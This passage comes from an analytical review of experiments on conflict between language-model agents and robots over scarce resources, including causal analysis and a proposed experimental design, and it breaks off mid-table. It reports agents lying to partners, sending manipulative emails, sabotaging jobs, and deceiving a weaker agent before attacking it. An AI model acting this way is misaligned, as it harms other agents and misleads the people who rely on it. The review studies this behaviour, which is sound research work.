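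The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. The researchers deliberately varied only the models, so this again suggests that agents with similar bodies and needs can behave very differently. But a population can also die out by neglecting its own upkeep, so collapse doesn't measure aggression.

The same model also behaved differently in the mixed world than among copies of itself, so a model's attack rate in a group may depend partly on its neighbours. Tests that pair identical agents, such as the one without food, cannot show how a model that never attacks its own copies would respond to a more aggressive model.

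## Do agents without bodies come into conflict over scarce digital resources?

Language-model agents without bodies do come into conflict over scarce digital resources, but researchers use "conflict" for at least three outcomes: agents collectively demand more than is available, deceive a competitor, or harm or remove one. Over-demand and deception are fairly well documented. There is much less evidence about removal, the closest equivalent to firing a beam, because few experiments give agents without bodies any way to attack.

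### Survival without a map

*The Energy Society* keeps the threat of shutdown found in some grid experiments but has no grid. Its five agents run on small models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and spend energy on every token (a word or part of a word) they generate. The amount rises with the square root of the model's size, so a 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units of energy per 1,000 tokens and a 9-billion-parameter one uses 45. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, called "jobs", worth 200, 500 or 800 units. If several agents solve the same job, they split the reward. An agent that reaches zero stops operating until another donates energy to it.

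The researchers prompted each agent to maximize its own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative version. They ran each version five times, for up to 30 rounds per run.

The scarcity test cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6. In the competitive version, the three smallest models still stayed active for all 30 rounds. Of the two larger models, one lasted an average of 9.2 rounds, down from 14.0, and the other lasted 7.2, up from 5.2. Agents chose the same job 17.2 times per run, up from 12.8.

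This was mild scarcity at most. Each agent could attempt only one job per round, so six jobs were still enough for all five agents. Only the best-paid jobs, which fell from four to two, were in short supply.

In a separate variant, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a job, so that nobody who attempted it earned anything. Only one agent, which ran on Qwen3-8B, did this. It used sabotage four times across all the competitive runs, which was 8% of its actions.

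The price of sabotage was low, but sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so the saboteur could not do a job itself that turn. It had to guess which of the 12 jobs a competitor would choose, and it received none of the reward the competitor lost. In the two-avatar payoff model, attacking brings no net gain when there is enough for everyone, and the same reasoning applies here. The rarity of sabotage is therefore weak evidence that agents without bodies are peaceful.

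The researchers did not test scarcity and sabotage together. Each variant changed one feature of the original setup, so agents that could sabotage always had 12 jobs to choose from. Sabotage was also milder than removing an avatar from a grid, because it cancelled a job but left the competitor active.

Agents could also influence each other through the recommendations they exchanged before choosing their actions. In the competitive version, they more often recommended the same job to several others while leaving themselves out of it. Agents that followed this advice risked having to split the reward. Giving advice did not use up a turn, which may explain why self-serving advice was more common than sabotage. Some of this advice may also have come from poor planning.

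### Demanding more than there is

Agents can overload a shared resource without any means of attacking each other. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a server with 20 TFLOPS (trillion calculations per second) of computing power per round. Each agent could request between 2 and 8 TFLOPS. If the total requested, *X*, was more than 20, the server multiplied every request by (20/*X*)², so the agents together received less than the 20 TFLOPS available. The table applies this rule to four cases.

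| Requests | One agent receives | Each of the other four receives | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All request 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| One requests 8, the others 4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
| One requests 4, the others 8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| All request 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

An agent receives more by requesting more, whatever the others do. But if all five request the maximum, each gets half of what it could have had. The game therefore has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed and fear as reasons to defect, like most of the dilemmas in Gathering.

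Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. One made an agent's own work its main goal, another put staying within the server's capacity first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. Agents overloaded the server under all three, though less severely when the prompt did not put their own work first. Some agents kept their requests high even after seeing reports of the lost capacity.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a similar result in another resource-allocation game. Gemini Pro agents told to maximize their immediate gain converged to the Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. If agents on the shared server maximized only computing power, their equilibrium would be for everyone to request 8.

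Earlier work found the same problem with resources that regrow. In GovSim (2024), language-model agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, and can discuss their choices. Most of the models tested exhausted the stock, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. A 2025 reproduction confirmed that large models could sustain the stock, but smaller ones failed unless the prompt encouraged them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Unlike the avatars in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, agents in GovSim could not remove each other to protect the stock.

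Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied scarcity more systematically. Seven agents, running on small, old models such as GPT-2, repeatedly chose whether to use a resource or hold back. The resource had a capacity of between one and six users. If the number of users stayed within capacity, each user gained a point and each agent that held back lost one. If it exceeded capacity, each user lost a point and the others each gained one. Johnson ran the main experiments 20 times at each capacity, for 500 rounds each.

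Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication. The simplest consisted of agents making independent random choices, and the most sophisticated combined different models with learning and a tendency to form groups. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest population caused the fewest overloads. Above that level, the more sophisticated populations did better. The crossover point was about the same with 11 and 15 agents.

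However, the setup gave the simplest agents an advantage. Johnson set their chance of using the resource to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With a capacity of one, each of the seven agents would try to use it one time in seven, and together they would overload it in only about 26% of rounds. The most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5%. The simplest agents may have done well because Johnson matched their behaviour to the capacity in advance, rather than because they were simple.

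Johnson calls the agents "physical" because they represent software running on devices such as cars and medical monitors. But they have no location in the task, and their only choice is to use the resource or hold back. Johnson's "tribes" are clusters of agents with similar tendencies to follow or oppose their models' predictions, and they cannot attack each other. Some agents won 84.2% of the time when capacity was one, but probably mostly by holding back, which was the winning choice in every overloaded round, rather than by taking the resource from others.

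Excessive requests harm other agents. In the shared-server game, when one agent raises its request from 4 to 8 while the others request 4, each of the others loses 1.2 TFLOPS. But studies of Gathering count only firing the beam as aggression, not eating. Excessive requests are more like eating, so comparing them with avatars' beam use would compare consumption in one group with attacks in the other.

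### Deceiving a competitor

Agents without bodies can also gain an advantage by controlling what others believe. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, one agent knew the value of every target on a map and reported the values to a partner that could not check them. The prompt told both agents to maximize the team's score first and their own score second. Of the first agent's 128 reports, 72 were false. In one round, it reported a target worth 2 points as worth nothing and a target worth 1 point as worth 2. The partner took the second target and left the better one for the agent that had lied. The team's total would have been the same if they had swapped targets.

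The agents were drones in name only, since choosing a target involved no travel and neither agent could obstruct the other. The experiment also did not vary the supply of good targets, so the results do not show whether scarcity made lying more common.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, provide some evidence about scarcity. They analysed 2,583 emails between agents running vending-machine businesses that competed for the same customers. The emails came from 20 simulations that each covered a year, and the agents ran on 13 models. The main classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained false factual claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. About 65% of the misaligned emails were false claims.

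Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for their simulation had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). An increase of this size would raise a rate of 10% to about 15%. The odds ratio fell to 1.36 when a Gemini model classified the emails, 1.31 when a GPT model did, and 1.10 when the researchers counted only emails that all three classifiers had flagged. The confidence intervals for all three lower estimates included 1, the value for no effect.

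Li and colleagues did not assign stock levels at random, so something else may explain the association. Agents that are running low presumably write more emails about payments and deliveries, which gives them more chances to make a false claim. Most of the false claims concerned past payments or product transfers. The main classifier checked summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 false claims and found no confirmed intention to deceive in any of them. An intention to deceive may not appear in such summaries, but many of the claims may have been mistakes.

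Low stock also differs from a scarcity of apples on a shared map because an agent could order more products from outside suppliers, so its shortage did not necessarily mean that a competitor had taken anything. Falling revenue might be a better sign of losing customers to competitors. It had no clear association with misaligned emails, but the estimate was very imprecise. Receiving a misaligned email from the same competitor had a slightly stronger association than low stock did, with an odds ratio of 1.65.

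Agents without bodies can also use hostile language. During the debates in *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), agents that reviewed each other's proposals sometimes wrote aggressively or criticized opponents to protect themselves. Competitive behaviour became less frequent with a fair judge, but increasing the number of debaters from four to ten had no significant effect.

### Harming or removing a competitor

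Huang and colleagues came closer to letting agents exclude one another, in an experiment with a queue for a single graphics processor (GPU). Agents A, B and C each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of GPU time were cheap, but after that the price rose beyond what any agent could afford. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue, but it could first move one other agent to the front.

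In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, and it never chose to help B. C often did the same for A. When this option was free, A and C tended to take turns until both had finished, which used up all 20 cheap hours and left none for B. Charging $80 for the option made this less common.

A and C excluded B without having bodies, but this was not clearly an attack. If nobody had changed the queue, the three six-hour stages would have used 18 hours, leaving too little time for anyone to complete a second stage. A and C therefore had a good reason to cooperate even if they didn't want to harm B. However, some of A's recorded reasoning was more hostile. A judged that both options would earn it the same profit and chose the one that would create instability for its competitors "at no cost to me". Sabotage in *The Energy Society* used up a turn, so the two results suggest that agents may disrupt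 competitors more readily when they give up nothing to do so. With six trials and different models and rules, this is only a possibility.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, gave agents a much stronger weapon. Their simulation, CIVA, begins with 25 GPT-4o agents that work in three factories and consume about one unit of resources a day. An agent can attack another, and a successful attack removes the victim and gives the attacker everything it had. The chance of success depends on how much richer the attacker is:

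1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(attacker's resources − victim's resources)</sup>)

An attack has a 50% chance of success if the two agents are equally rich, and a 73% chance if the attacker is one unit richer. A failed attack has no effect. If both agents hold 8 units, an attack therefore gains the attacker 4 units on average, enough to live on for about four days, and the only direct risk is possible retaliation.

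The agents do attack. In one published case, an agent sent misleading messages to a weaker neighbour to make it less wary and then attacked it. In another, an agent demanded resources, was refused, and attacked. The agents did not have to chase a victim or take aim, so language-model agents can evidently attack without moving around a map. But these agents are not entirely without bodies, since each one has a workplace, sees only some of its neighbours, and can be killed.

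CIVA also cannot show how much scarcity contributed. The factories could produce less than 25 units a day in total, so the initial population was always short of resources. Zhang and colleagues kept these conditions constant and used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values. Communities collapsed quickly when the prompts reduced the agents' concern for others, and betrayal was more frequent when the prompts emphasized power. Agents facing the same shortage with the same weapon can therefore behave very differently, as they did in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment on a grid.

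*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that independently varied two kinds of threat among 25 agents in two groups. The researchers repeatedly added statements to the agents' prompts about whether the other group threatened their safety and resources (a realistic threat) and whether it threatened their values and traditions (a symbolic threat). Realistic threat increased hostile actions about twice as much as symbolic threat on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Symbolic threat added almost nothing when a realistic threat was already present.

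This experiment shows that beliefs about a threat can increase hostility even when the material supply is the same, but not how agents without bodies respond to scarcity. The agents lived in a virtual town, and physically separating the groups reduced hostile actions overall, so location mattered. No resource actually ran short. The prompts stated that the agents felt threatened, and the statements about realistic threat combined physical danger with the loss of resources. Hostile actions also included shouting and verbal attacks, which are much milder than removing a competitor.

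### When an agent forgets to release a lock

An agent can block another agent's access to a resource without competing for it. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks involving contradictory reports, shared files and shared permissions. The models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, failed between 58% and 72% of the final steps, often because they did not release a file lock or hand work over to another agent.

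Agents seem to have left locks closed because of poor coordination rather than aggression, although a closed lock alone could suggest that an agent was keeping a competitor out. The tasks rewarded agents for releasing locks, and keeping one brought no advantage. The other agents appeared only through messages, logs and files, so there was no live competitor to exclude. GPT-6 Astra also often stopped before finishing the cleanup, although it reached its step limit in only 1% of tasks.

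The models had similar trouble with steps that did not involve keeping anyone out, failing between 83% and 97% of checks on whether they had acted within the right period. Lai and colleagues also found that models passed 28.1% of a set of tasks when they only had to investigate a conflict, but 11.0% when they had to fix it. Agents may therefore recognize that another agent needs access and still fail to provide it.

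A better test of aggression would compare how long agents hold a lock when nobody is waiting for it, when a teammate is waiting, and when the agent waiting is a competitor whose failure would benefit them. Agents that simply forget to release the lock should hold it for a similar time in all three cases, while agents that deliberately exclude others should hold it longer when the competitor is waiting.

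### What the lack of a weapon hides

The table compares what agents could do to each other in these experiments and whether the supply of resources changed.

| Experiment | Could an agent exclude another? | Did location matter? | Did supply vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Energy Society* | It could cancel a job, in one variant | No | Yes, in a different variant |
| Johnson | No | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, shared server | No | No | No |
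| Huang and colleagues, GPU queue | It could put another agent ahead | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Only by outcompeting it | No | Yes, but not by assignment |
| Zhang and colleagues | It could kill another agent | Partly | No |

None of these experiments varied the supply while also letting agents without bodies remove a competitor, so they cannot show whether scarcity makes such agents attack.

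Some attempts to exclude rivals may go uncounted because they look like ordinary competition. In the vending-machine simulation, a business closes after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. An agent could cut its prices to try to force a rival to close, but Li and colleagues classify independent price cuts as normal business and count only what agents write in their emails. Their results therefore do not show how often agents tried to drive each other out.

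Without a weapon, agents also have no reason to attack out of fear and no way to restrain a competitor that takes too much. Suppose all five agents on Huang and colleagues' shared server each request 8 TFLOPS and receive 2. If one agent could lock out another, and the remaining four kept requesting 8, each would receive about 3.1. An agent that gave up one round's computing power to do this would lose 2 TFLOPS in that round but gain about 4.5 in total over the remaining four rounds. The lockout would also raise the total computing power in use from 10 TFLOPS to 12.5, much as tagging helped the orchard recover. But the other three agents would gain just as much without giving up any computing power, so each might wait for someone else to act.

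## Is rivalry a confound of embodiment or one of its effects?

Rivalry can be a confound or an effect of embodiment, depending on whether an experimenter added it alongside the bodies or the bodies themselves created it. The apples in Gathering are rival by design, and agents without bodies could have claimed the same apples by typing a number. Robots, however, need electricity and can block doorways without anyone programming them to. The distinction determines how much aggression a study should attribute to embodiment. In the invented example below, that amount could be as low as 1 attack or as high as 37.

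### Two causal pictures

In the first case, an experimenter picks a game that happens to include both bodies and rival resources. The bodies did not produce the rivalry, so the rivalry is a confounder. To measure the effect of bodies, a researcher should compare agents with and without bodies under the same resource conditions.

In the second picture, the body produces the rivalry. It needs energy that other bodies also need, and it fills space that no other body can use at the same time. Rivalry is then a mediator, a factor through which a cause produces its effect. A researcher who compared only agents with the same resources would leave out part of the body's effect on aggression.

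If agents with bodies always have rival resources and attack often, attack counts alone can't show whether rivalry is a confound of embodiment or one of its effects. Researchers have to look at how the experiment works. One way is to ask whether the resource would still be rival if the bodies were removed and nothing else changed. Floor space would not be, but apples would if agents could claim them by message.

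*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients who get headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect includes any effect of the extra aspirin, so it measures whether the drug benefits patients who take aspirin as they normally would. The controlled direct effect is the difference the drug makes when every patient takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. Doctors deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment need to know this effect with and without aspirin.

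Let *x* be whether the agents have a body (the cause), *z* the kind of resource they face (the mediator), and *Y*<sub>*xz*</sub> the number of attacks (the outcome) when an experimenter sets both. The controlled direct effect of changing the cause from *x*\* to *x* is the average of *Y*<sub>*xz*</sub> − *Y*<sub>*x*\**z*</sub>. The total effect is the average of *Y*<sub>*x*</sub> − *Y*<sub>*x*\*</sub>, where the mediator takes whatever value the cause gives it.

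Direct and indirect effects can work in opposite directions. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself makes clots more likely. If a body makes attacks harder but also gives agents more to fight over, its total effect on aggression could be close to zero even if both effects are strong.

A further difficulty is that "embodiment" covers several different treatments. One avatar may be solid but never hungry, while another may need food but pass through its neighbours. If their effects differ, a result for one need not apply to the other. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a treatment comes in several versions. A trial of "exercise" might include both swimming and boxing, which carry different risks of injury, so its average result would depend on how many people did each. The choice of version can also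 introduce bias, since a researcher who hopes to observe conflict may choose both a more vulnerable body and a smaller supply of food.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They are attacks per 100 encounters, where an encounter is any occasion on which one agent could attack another.

| Resources | With bodies | Without bodies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival and scarce | 40 | 34 | 6 |
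| Rival and abundant | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-rival and scarce | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Non-rival and abundant | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The usual comparison is between avatars that are short of apples (40 attacks) and chatbots that share a readable file (3 attacks), a difference of 37. If both groups face rival and scarce resources, having a body adds 6 attacks. The other 31 come from the change in resources among agents without bodies. The next table shows which question each number can be used to answer.

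| Question | Comparison | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| How much do bodies and scarce rival resources add together? | 40 − 3 | 37 |
| How much does a body add when agents already compete for scarce resources? | 40 − 34 | 6 |
| How much does a body add when agents share plentiful files? | 4 − 3 | 1 |
| How much do scarce rival resources add when agents have no bodies? | 34 − 3 | 31 |
| How many attacks among agents with bodies would plentiful, non-rival resources prevent? | 40 − 4 | 36 |

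In the first causal picture, the body doesn't change the resources, so its effect is one of the four differences in the first table, depending on which resources the experimenter chose. In the second, the total effect of a body is 37, provided that having a body makes resources both rival and scarce.

We could reasonably divide the 37 attacks in two ways. One attributes 6 to the body and 31 to the resources. The other starts with agents without bodies that share plentiful files, adds the body first, which gives 1 more attack, and then changes the resources, which gives another 36. The body therefore accounts for either 16% or 3% of the difference. Since adding only the body gives 1 extra attack and changing only the resources gives 31, the remaining 5 occur only when both change. Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects measured from the same starting point always add up to the total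 in a linear system, but may not when the cause and the mediator interact, as they do here.

Even the claim that bodies matter more under scarcity depends on the choice of scale. Pearl measures effects as differences but notes that researchers could use ratios instead. Having a body raises the number of attacks from 34 to 40 when resources are rival and scarce, and from 3 to 4 when they are non-rival and abundant. The first increase is larger as a difference (6 attacks compared with 1) but smaller as a percentage (18% compared with 33%). A researcher who reported only percentages would conclude that bodies matter less when agents compete for scarce resources.

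Suppose instead that having a body makes resources rival but the experimenter sets the supply. Suppose also that giving agents bodies raises attacks from 3 to 10 when the supply is abundant and from 5 to 40 when it is scarce. The total effect of embodiment is then 7 attacks in the first case and 35 in the second, a fivefold difference, even though bodies create rivalry in both.

### Does scarcity belong to embodiment?

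Christov-Moore and colleagues make a good case that embodiment brings resource needs with it, at least in the physical world. They call vulnerability and mortality inevitable constraints of living there, which is why a body needs constant upkeep. On this view, an experiment that gives robots and chatbots the same energy needs removes part of the effect of embodiment it was designed to measure. A warehouse owner who buys 50 robots also has to keep 50 batteries charged, so the total effect of embodiment, including the effect of energy needs, is a more useful guide to what will happen in the warehouse.

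A robot can need energy without being short of it. Suppose each robot in a warehouse needs two hours of charging a day. A single charger can serve twelve robots if they take turns, but not thirteen. The robots' bodies create the demand for electricity, but the warehouse owner decides how many chargers to install, so even for physical robots, scarcity is only partly an effect of embodiment.

Mortality also doesn't necessarily make agents more aggressive. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect vulnerable agents to benefit from cooperating over long periods, because restricting others can reduce an agent's own future options. They cite an experiment in which two agents both had to maintain themselves to survive. An agent helped only when the designers made its partner's needs part of its own internal drive; seeing the partner's condition was not enough. Two studies could therefore give agents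 equally fragile bodies and observe opposite behaviour.

The argument for separating scarcity from embodiment is stronger in simulations, where a designer can give a body any needs or none. Christov-Moore and colleagues list physical limits that could be added to a simulated agent. Its sensors can become less precise as damage accumulates, its movements can weaken when energy is low, and each action can draw on a limited store. A programmer could include or omit any of these. The list also includes a limit on computation, which would work just as well for a chatbot.

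*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) studies what it calls an embodied mortal agent, whose simulated body has a condition represented by a single, steadily declining number. The researchers describe the agent as an engineered combination of embodiment, participation in language and precariousness, meaning that its continued existence is at risk. They tested only one configuration and have not yet varied how the body declines. An agent whose body never declined would still be embodied, but nothing would threaten its survival. Conversely, the agents in *The Energy Society* have no bodies but shut down when they run out of energy.

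We could ask whether every embodied agent needs scarce resources, or only the ones we know best. Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies a similar test to intelligence, counting a property as a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it. By that test, the need for energy is not a requirement of embodiment if avatars count as embodied, since many avatars never need to eat. Someone who counts only physical bodies as embodied could reasonably consider it a requirement.

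A third argument is that agents without bodies also depend on physical resources. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that digital systems can't exist without physical infrastructure. Humans mostly live near the Earth's surface, but they dig deep mines for metal. An AI could similarly want matter and energy to build more computers or cool its processors, even if it placed no value on the physical world itself. It could therefore still compete with others for resources without having a body.

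Even if bodies always make resources rival and scarce, the total effect in the example depends on what the agents would have faced without bodies. If agents without bodies already compete for scarce computing power, they make 34 attacks per 100 encounters, and giving them bodies adds 6 instead of 37. But an agent that depends on electricity does not have to compete for it during a particular task if its provider supplies plenty.

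### Two bodies and one doorway

Space is the best example of rivalry that comes from bodies. Two solid bodies cannot occupy the same spot, even if they have unlimited food and never need to recharge. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes doorways, hallways and corridor intersections as places where robots often compete for space with people and each other, and where standard navigation methods perform poorly.

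Richard Vaughan's group at Simon Fraser University studied whether robots could settle conflicts over space with displays of aggression, as many animals do. In the experiments in *Rage Amongst the Machines* (Zuluaga, 2005), six simulated robots travelled back and forth between two rooms. Each trip counted as one delivery, and one robot's deliveries did not reduce the number available to the others, so the robots competed only for space in the doorways and corridors.

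When two robots met head-on, both backed away. Each robot had a minimum distance at which it would tolerate the other, from about half a metre to two and a half metres, and this distance was shorter at higher aggression levels. The more aggressive robot was therefore usually the first to drive forward again, while the other kept retreating until there was room to pass, and neither was damaged.

The researchers compared two ways of setting the aggression level with a control condition that had no displays. In that condition, a blocked robot "panicked" by turning and moving at random until its path was clear. The table shows the average number of trips the six robots completed. Trials lasted 30 minutes on the first map and an hour on the second, which was larger and had longer narrow corridors.

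| Response to a blocked path | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Panic, with no display | 28.0 | 25.1 |
| Display, with a random level of aggression | 87.3 | 65.5 |
| Display, with aggression rising as the trip goes on | 79.5 | 112.9 |
| Estimated maximum if robots never met | 126 | 132 |

On the first map, robots without displays completed only 22% of the trips they could have made without getting in each other's way. Random aggression roughly tripled the number of completed trips. Making robots more aggressive as their trips went on was slightly worse than random aggression on the first map, but much better on the second. Zuluaga suggests that robots on the first map often met about halfway through their trips, when their aggression levels were similar and conflicts took longer to settle.

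Some of the benefit may have come from avoiding panic, a very inefficient response to a blocked path. A simple rule giving one robot priority might have worked as well as a display. Zuluaga reports that a fixed ranking of the robots performed about as well as random aggression in an earlier study by Vaughan and colleagues.

Zuluaga later based aggression on how long a robot had spent in the current narrow passage, so that the robot with more progress to lose would usually win. In a new set of trials on the first map, the average was 75.3 trips with this rule and 65.5 with random aggression. Two real robots, each about half a metre across, then drove in opposite directions around a small loop with metre-wide corridors, where they could not pass each other. They had about 30 fights in 20 minutes. Both robots stopped and waited, and the less aggressive one backed away first. The real robots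 also completed more work with the new rule than with random aggression, although there were only three trials of each.

These experiments show that bodies can create frequent conflicts even when only space is scarce. But the researchers programmed the displays and all the robots served the same team, so the results do not show that bodies make agents want to attack. The displays would also count as aggression in a study that measured fights, which would record 30 in 20 minutes, but not in one that measured injuries, because there were none.

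In *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, Mitra and Shell tested when displays are worthwhile. They used two real robots, each 33 centimetres wide, in a passage about 53 centimetres wide, so only one could pass at a time. The robots bumped into each other, backed up and advanced again until one left the passage. Displays worked well when the robots met near either end, because they were short and usually favoured the robot that had travelled farther. When the robots met near the middle of a long passage, their aggression levels were similar and the contest took longer. A fixed rule about which robot had priority was then more efficient.

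A fixed rule could also prevent one robot from completing any work. In some of Mitra and Shell's simulations, the robot with priority pushed the other out of the passage every time they met, and completed more than 15 laps while the other completed none. A low rate of fighting therefore does not prove that agents have equal access to a resource.

Robots can also share a passage without displays of aggression. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) proposes a method meant to let robots get through a narrow corridor without a central controller or explicit messages. The method is based on a mathematical model of how agents come to favour one option over another. The corridor is rival because the robots' bodies take up space in it, but whether they fight over it depends on their programs.

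### Can agents have bodies without any rivalry?

Agents with solid bodies cannot be completely free of rivalry, because they compete for space. In the invented example, "non-rival" can therefore refer only to the food or other resource that the experimenter supplies. In both non-rival conditions, agents with bodies made 1 more attack than agents without them. Competition for space could account for that difference, so it would be a mistake to describe it as the effect of embodiment with all rivalry removed.

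Solid bodies can also make a non-rival resource rival. If an apple tree never runs out of apples but has room for only one avatar beside it, the avatar standing there keeps all the others from the apples. Experimenters could prevent this by giving every avatar the reward wherever it stands, or by spreading food across the whole floor, as Lim and colleagues did with fruit flies.

A large, open map would make space abundant, although each spot would still be rival. Agents would also meet less often, so the number of attacks could fall even if they were just as willing to fight. Counting attacks per encounter would help, but the remaining encounters might happen in different circumstances. Mitra and Shell found that changing the lengths of two robots' routes affected how often and where in the passage they met.

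Experimenters could remove competition for space by letting avatars pass through each other. These avatars would still count as embodied if a beam could hit them, because they would have a location, local senses and a vulnerable body. The difference in attacks between these avatars and solid ones would show how much solidity contributed. Under the second causal picture, this contribution is part of the total effect of having a solid body, so researchers should not adjust for it as a confounder.

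This test has no exact counterpart for agents without bodies. The controlled direct effect requires researchers to hold the mediator equal across groups, but an agent with no location cannot compete for floor space. A file lock could reasonably stand in for a doorway. Researchers could match how long each agent has to wait and what it loses by waiting, then compare how often agents try to force their way past. This would match the groups on competition for access, though a lock cannot reproduce the risk of a collision.

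## How can an experiment cross scarcity with embodiment?

To separate the effects of bodies, rivalry and scarcity, an experiment has to test every combination of the three (a factorial design). With two levels of each factor, this gives eight conditions, which researchers could build from four environments, each with a scarce and a plentiful supply. Agents in all eight conditions need a way to exclude a competitor, because otherwise a low attack count might only mean that they had no way to attack.

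### Four environments

In each environment, two agents play for 1,000 steps and earn a point for each unit they collect. The table shows where the units come from.

| | Rival resource | Non-rival resource |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with bodies | A grid of apples, each of which goes to the first avatar to reach it | The same grid, with a separate copy of each apple for each avatar |
| Agents without bodies | A queue for a server that gives each slot to one agent | A store of records that both agents can read |

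On both grids, an avatar can use a beam to remove the other avatar for 25 steps. In the queue and the store, an agent can use a command to lock the other agent out, also for 25 steps. Each agent that reads a record earns a point, just as each avatar can earn a point from its own copy of an apple.

Avatars in the main experiment should be able to pass through each other, because solid avatars would still compete for floor space. Researchers could test solid avatars separately.

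The supply should follow a schedule that does not depend on what the agents do. If each agent can collect at most 0.2 units per step, as in the two-avatar payoff model, the ordinary grid and the queue could supply 0.2 units per step in the scarce conditions, so two agents that share equally get 0.1 each. Copied apples and records have to appear half as often, at 0.1 per step, because copying every apple at the full rate would give each avatar 0.2, as much as it could collect, and apples would no longer be scarce. In the plentiful conditions, the shared supplies would provide 0.4 per step and the copied ones 0.2. An agent that nobody attacks then earns the same whether the resource is rival or not, so rivalry isn't confounded with wealth.

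### Making the conditions comparable

An avatar has to walk to an apple, while a program can send a request immediately. Agents in the queue might therefore collect units faster and find the same supply scarcer. Researchers could prevent this with what psychologists call a yoked control, recording delays on the grid and replaying them in the queue. If an avatar took four steps to reach one apple and seven to reach the next, its counterpart would wait four steps for one slot and seven for the next. The recordings should come from peaceful runs at the same supply, since fighting on the grid would also cause delays.

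Replaying delays doesn't make the two tasks identical, because an avatar can choose a shorter route but its counterpart can't shorten a recorded delay. Slower harvesting may also be one way bodies affect aggression, and replaying the delays removes that part of the effect. A second queue without delays would show how much difference the delays make.

Whether attacking is worthwhile can depend on how long the victim is excluded. In the version of Gathering in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, two hits remove an avatar for 25 steps, while in the OpenHarvest game of Guo and colleagues, a single hit stops an agent from acting for 12. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version of Cleanup with the usual freeze shortened from 50 steps to 5, because language models take so long to choose each action. In the two-avatar payoff model with a supply of 0.2, an attack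 gains 4 points if the victim is away for 50 steps, 1.5 for 25 steps and 0.2 for 12, but loses 0.5 if the victim is away for only 5. A comparison between a grid and a queue with different exclusion lengths could therefore show a large difference that embodiment did not cause.

Attacks also need the same chance of success and the same downside for the attacker. If trained avatars hit their rival on 60% of attempts, the lockout command should fail 40% of the time, and a failed lockout should leave the attacker as badly off as a missed shot.

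Agents in all conditions should know the same amount about their rivals. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that could attack neighbours in a network and take their industrial capacity. Agents attacked more when they could see their neighbours' status, although they also preserved more of the shared stock. An avatar on the grid sees its rival only when the rival is within its window, so the queue and the store should show the rival's status as often as the avatar would see it. Researchers could replay the timing of these sightings from the recordings too.

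Other seemingly minor details can greatly change how often agents attack. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. The game had no map and ended at the first attack. With two agents, 65% of games ended in an attack. Adding a third agent raised this to 81.3%, and letting two agents exchange public messages lowered it to 42.5%. When Chupilkin told two agents that the game would last exactly 10 periods, every game ended in an attack, even though the program had the same 10-period limit in every version. All eight conditions should therefore have the same number of agents, the same opportunities to communicate and the same information about when the game ends.

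The apples also need to be in the same places at every level of supply. DeScioli and Wilson, in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, had people control avatars that could forage and fight for food worth real money. Costly fights were rare when the food was evenly spread. When food grew in patches, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win. If a researcher made apples scarce by removing all but one patch, the new layout might itself increase fighting.

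Reducing the number of choices can also make a task easier. When *The Energy Society* halved the number of jobs, two of its small models chose more of the hardest, best-paid jobs and succeeded at them more often. The researchers suggest that the shorter list may have made valuable jobs easier to identify. Experimenters could avoid this by varying how often units arrive while keeping the number of places or options the same.

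### Checking the match with payoffs

Before the main experiment, researchers could test whether attacking has the same consequences with and without bodies. They would write two simple programs, one that never attacks and one that attacks as soon as it can, and pair them in every combination. The table shows what each agent should earn over 30 steps, assuming that aiming takes 5 steps, an attack always succeeds and loses the attacker 0.5 points, and uncollected units disappear. If both agents attack, each is equally likely to fire first, and both lose the 0.5 points.

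| Resource | Neither attacks | Only attacker | Only victim | Both attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
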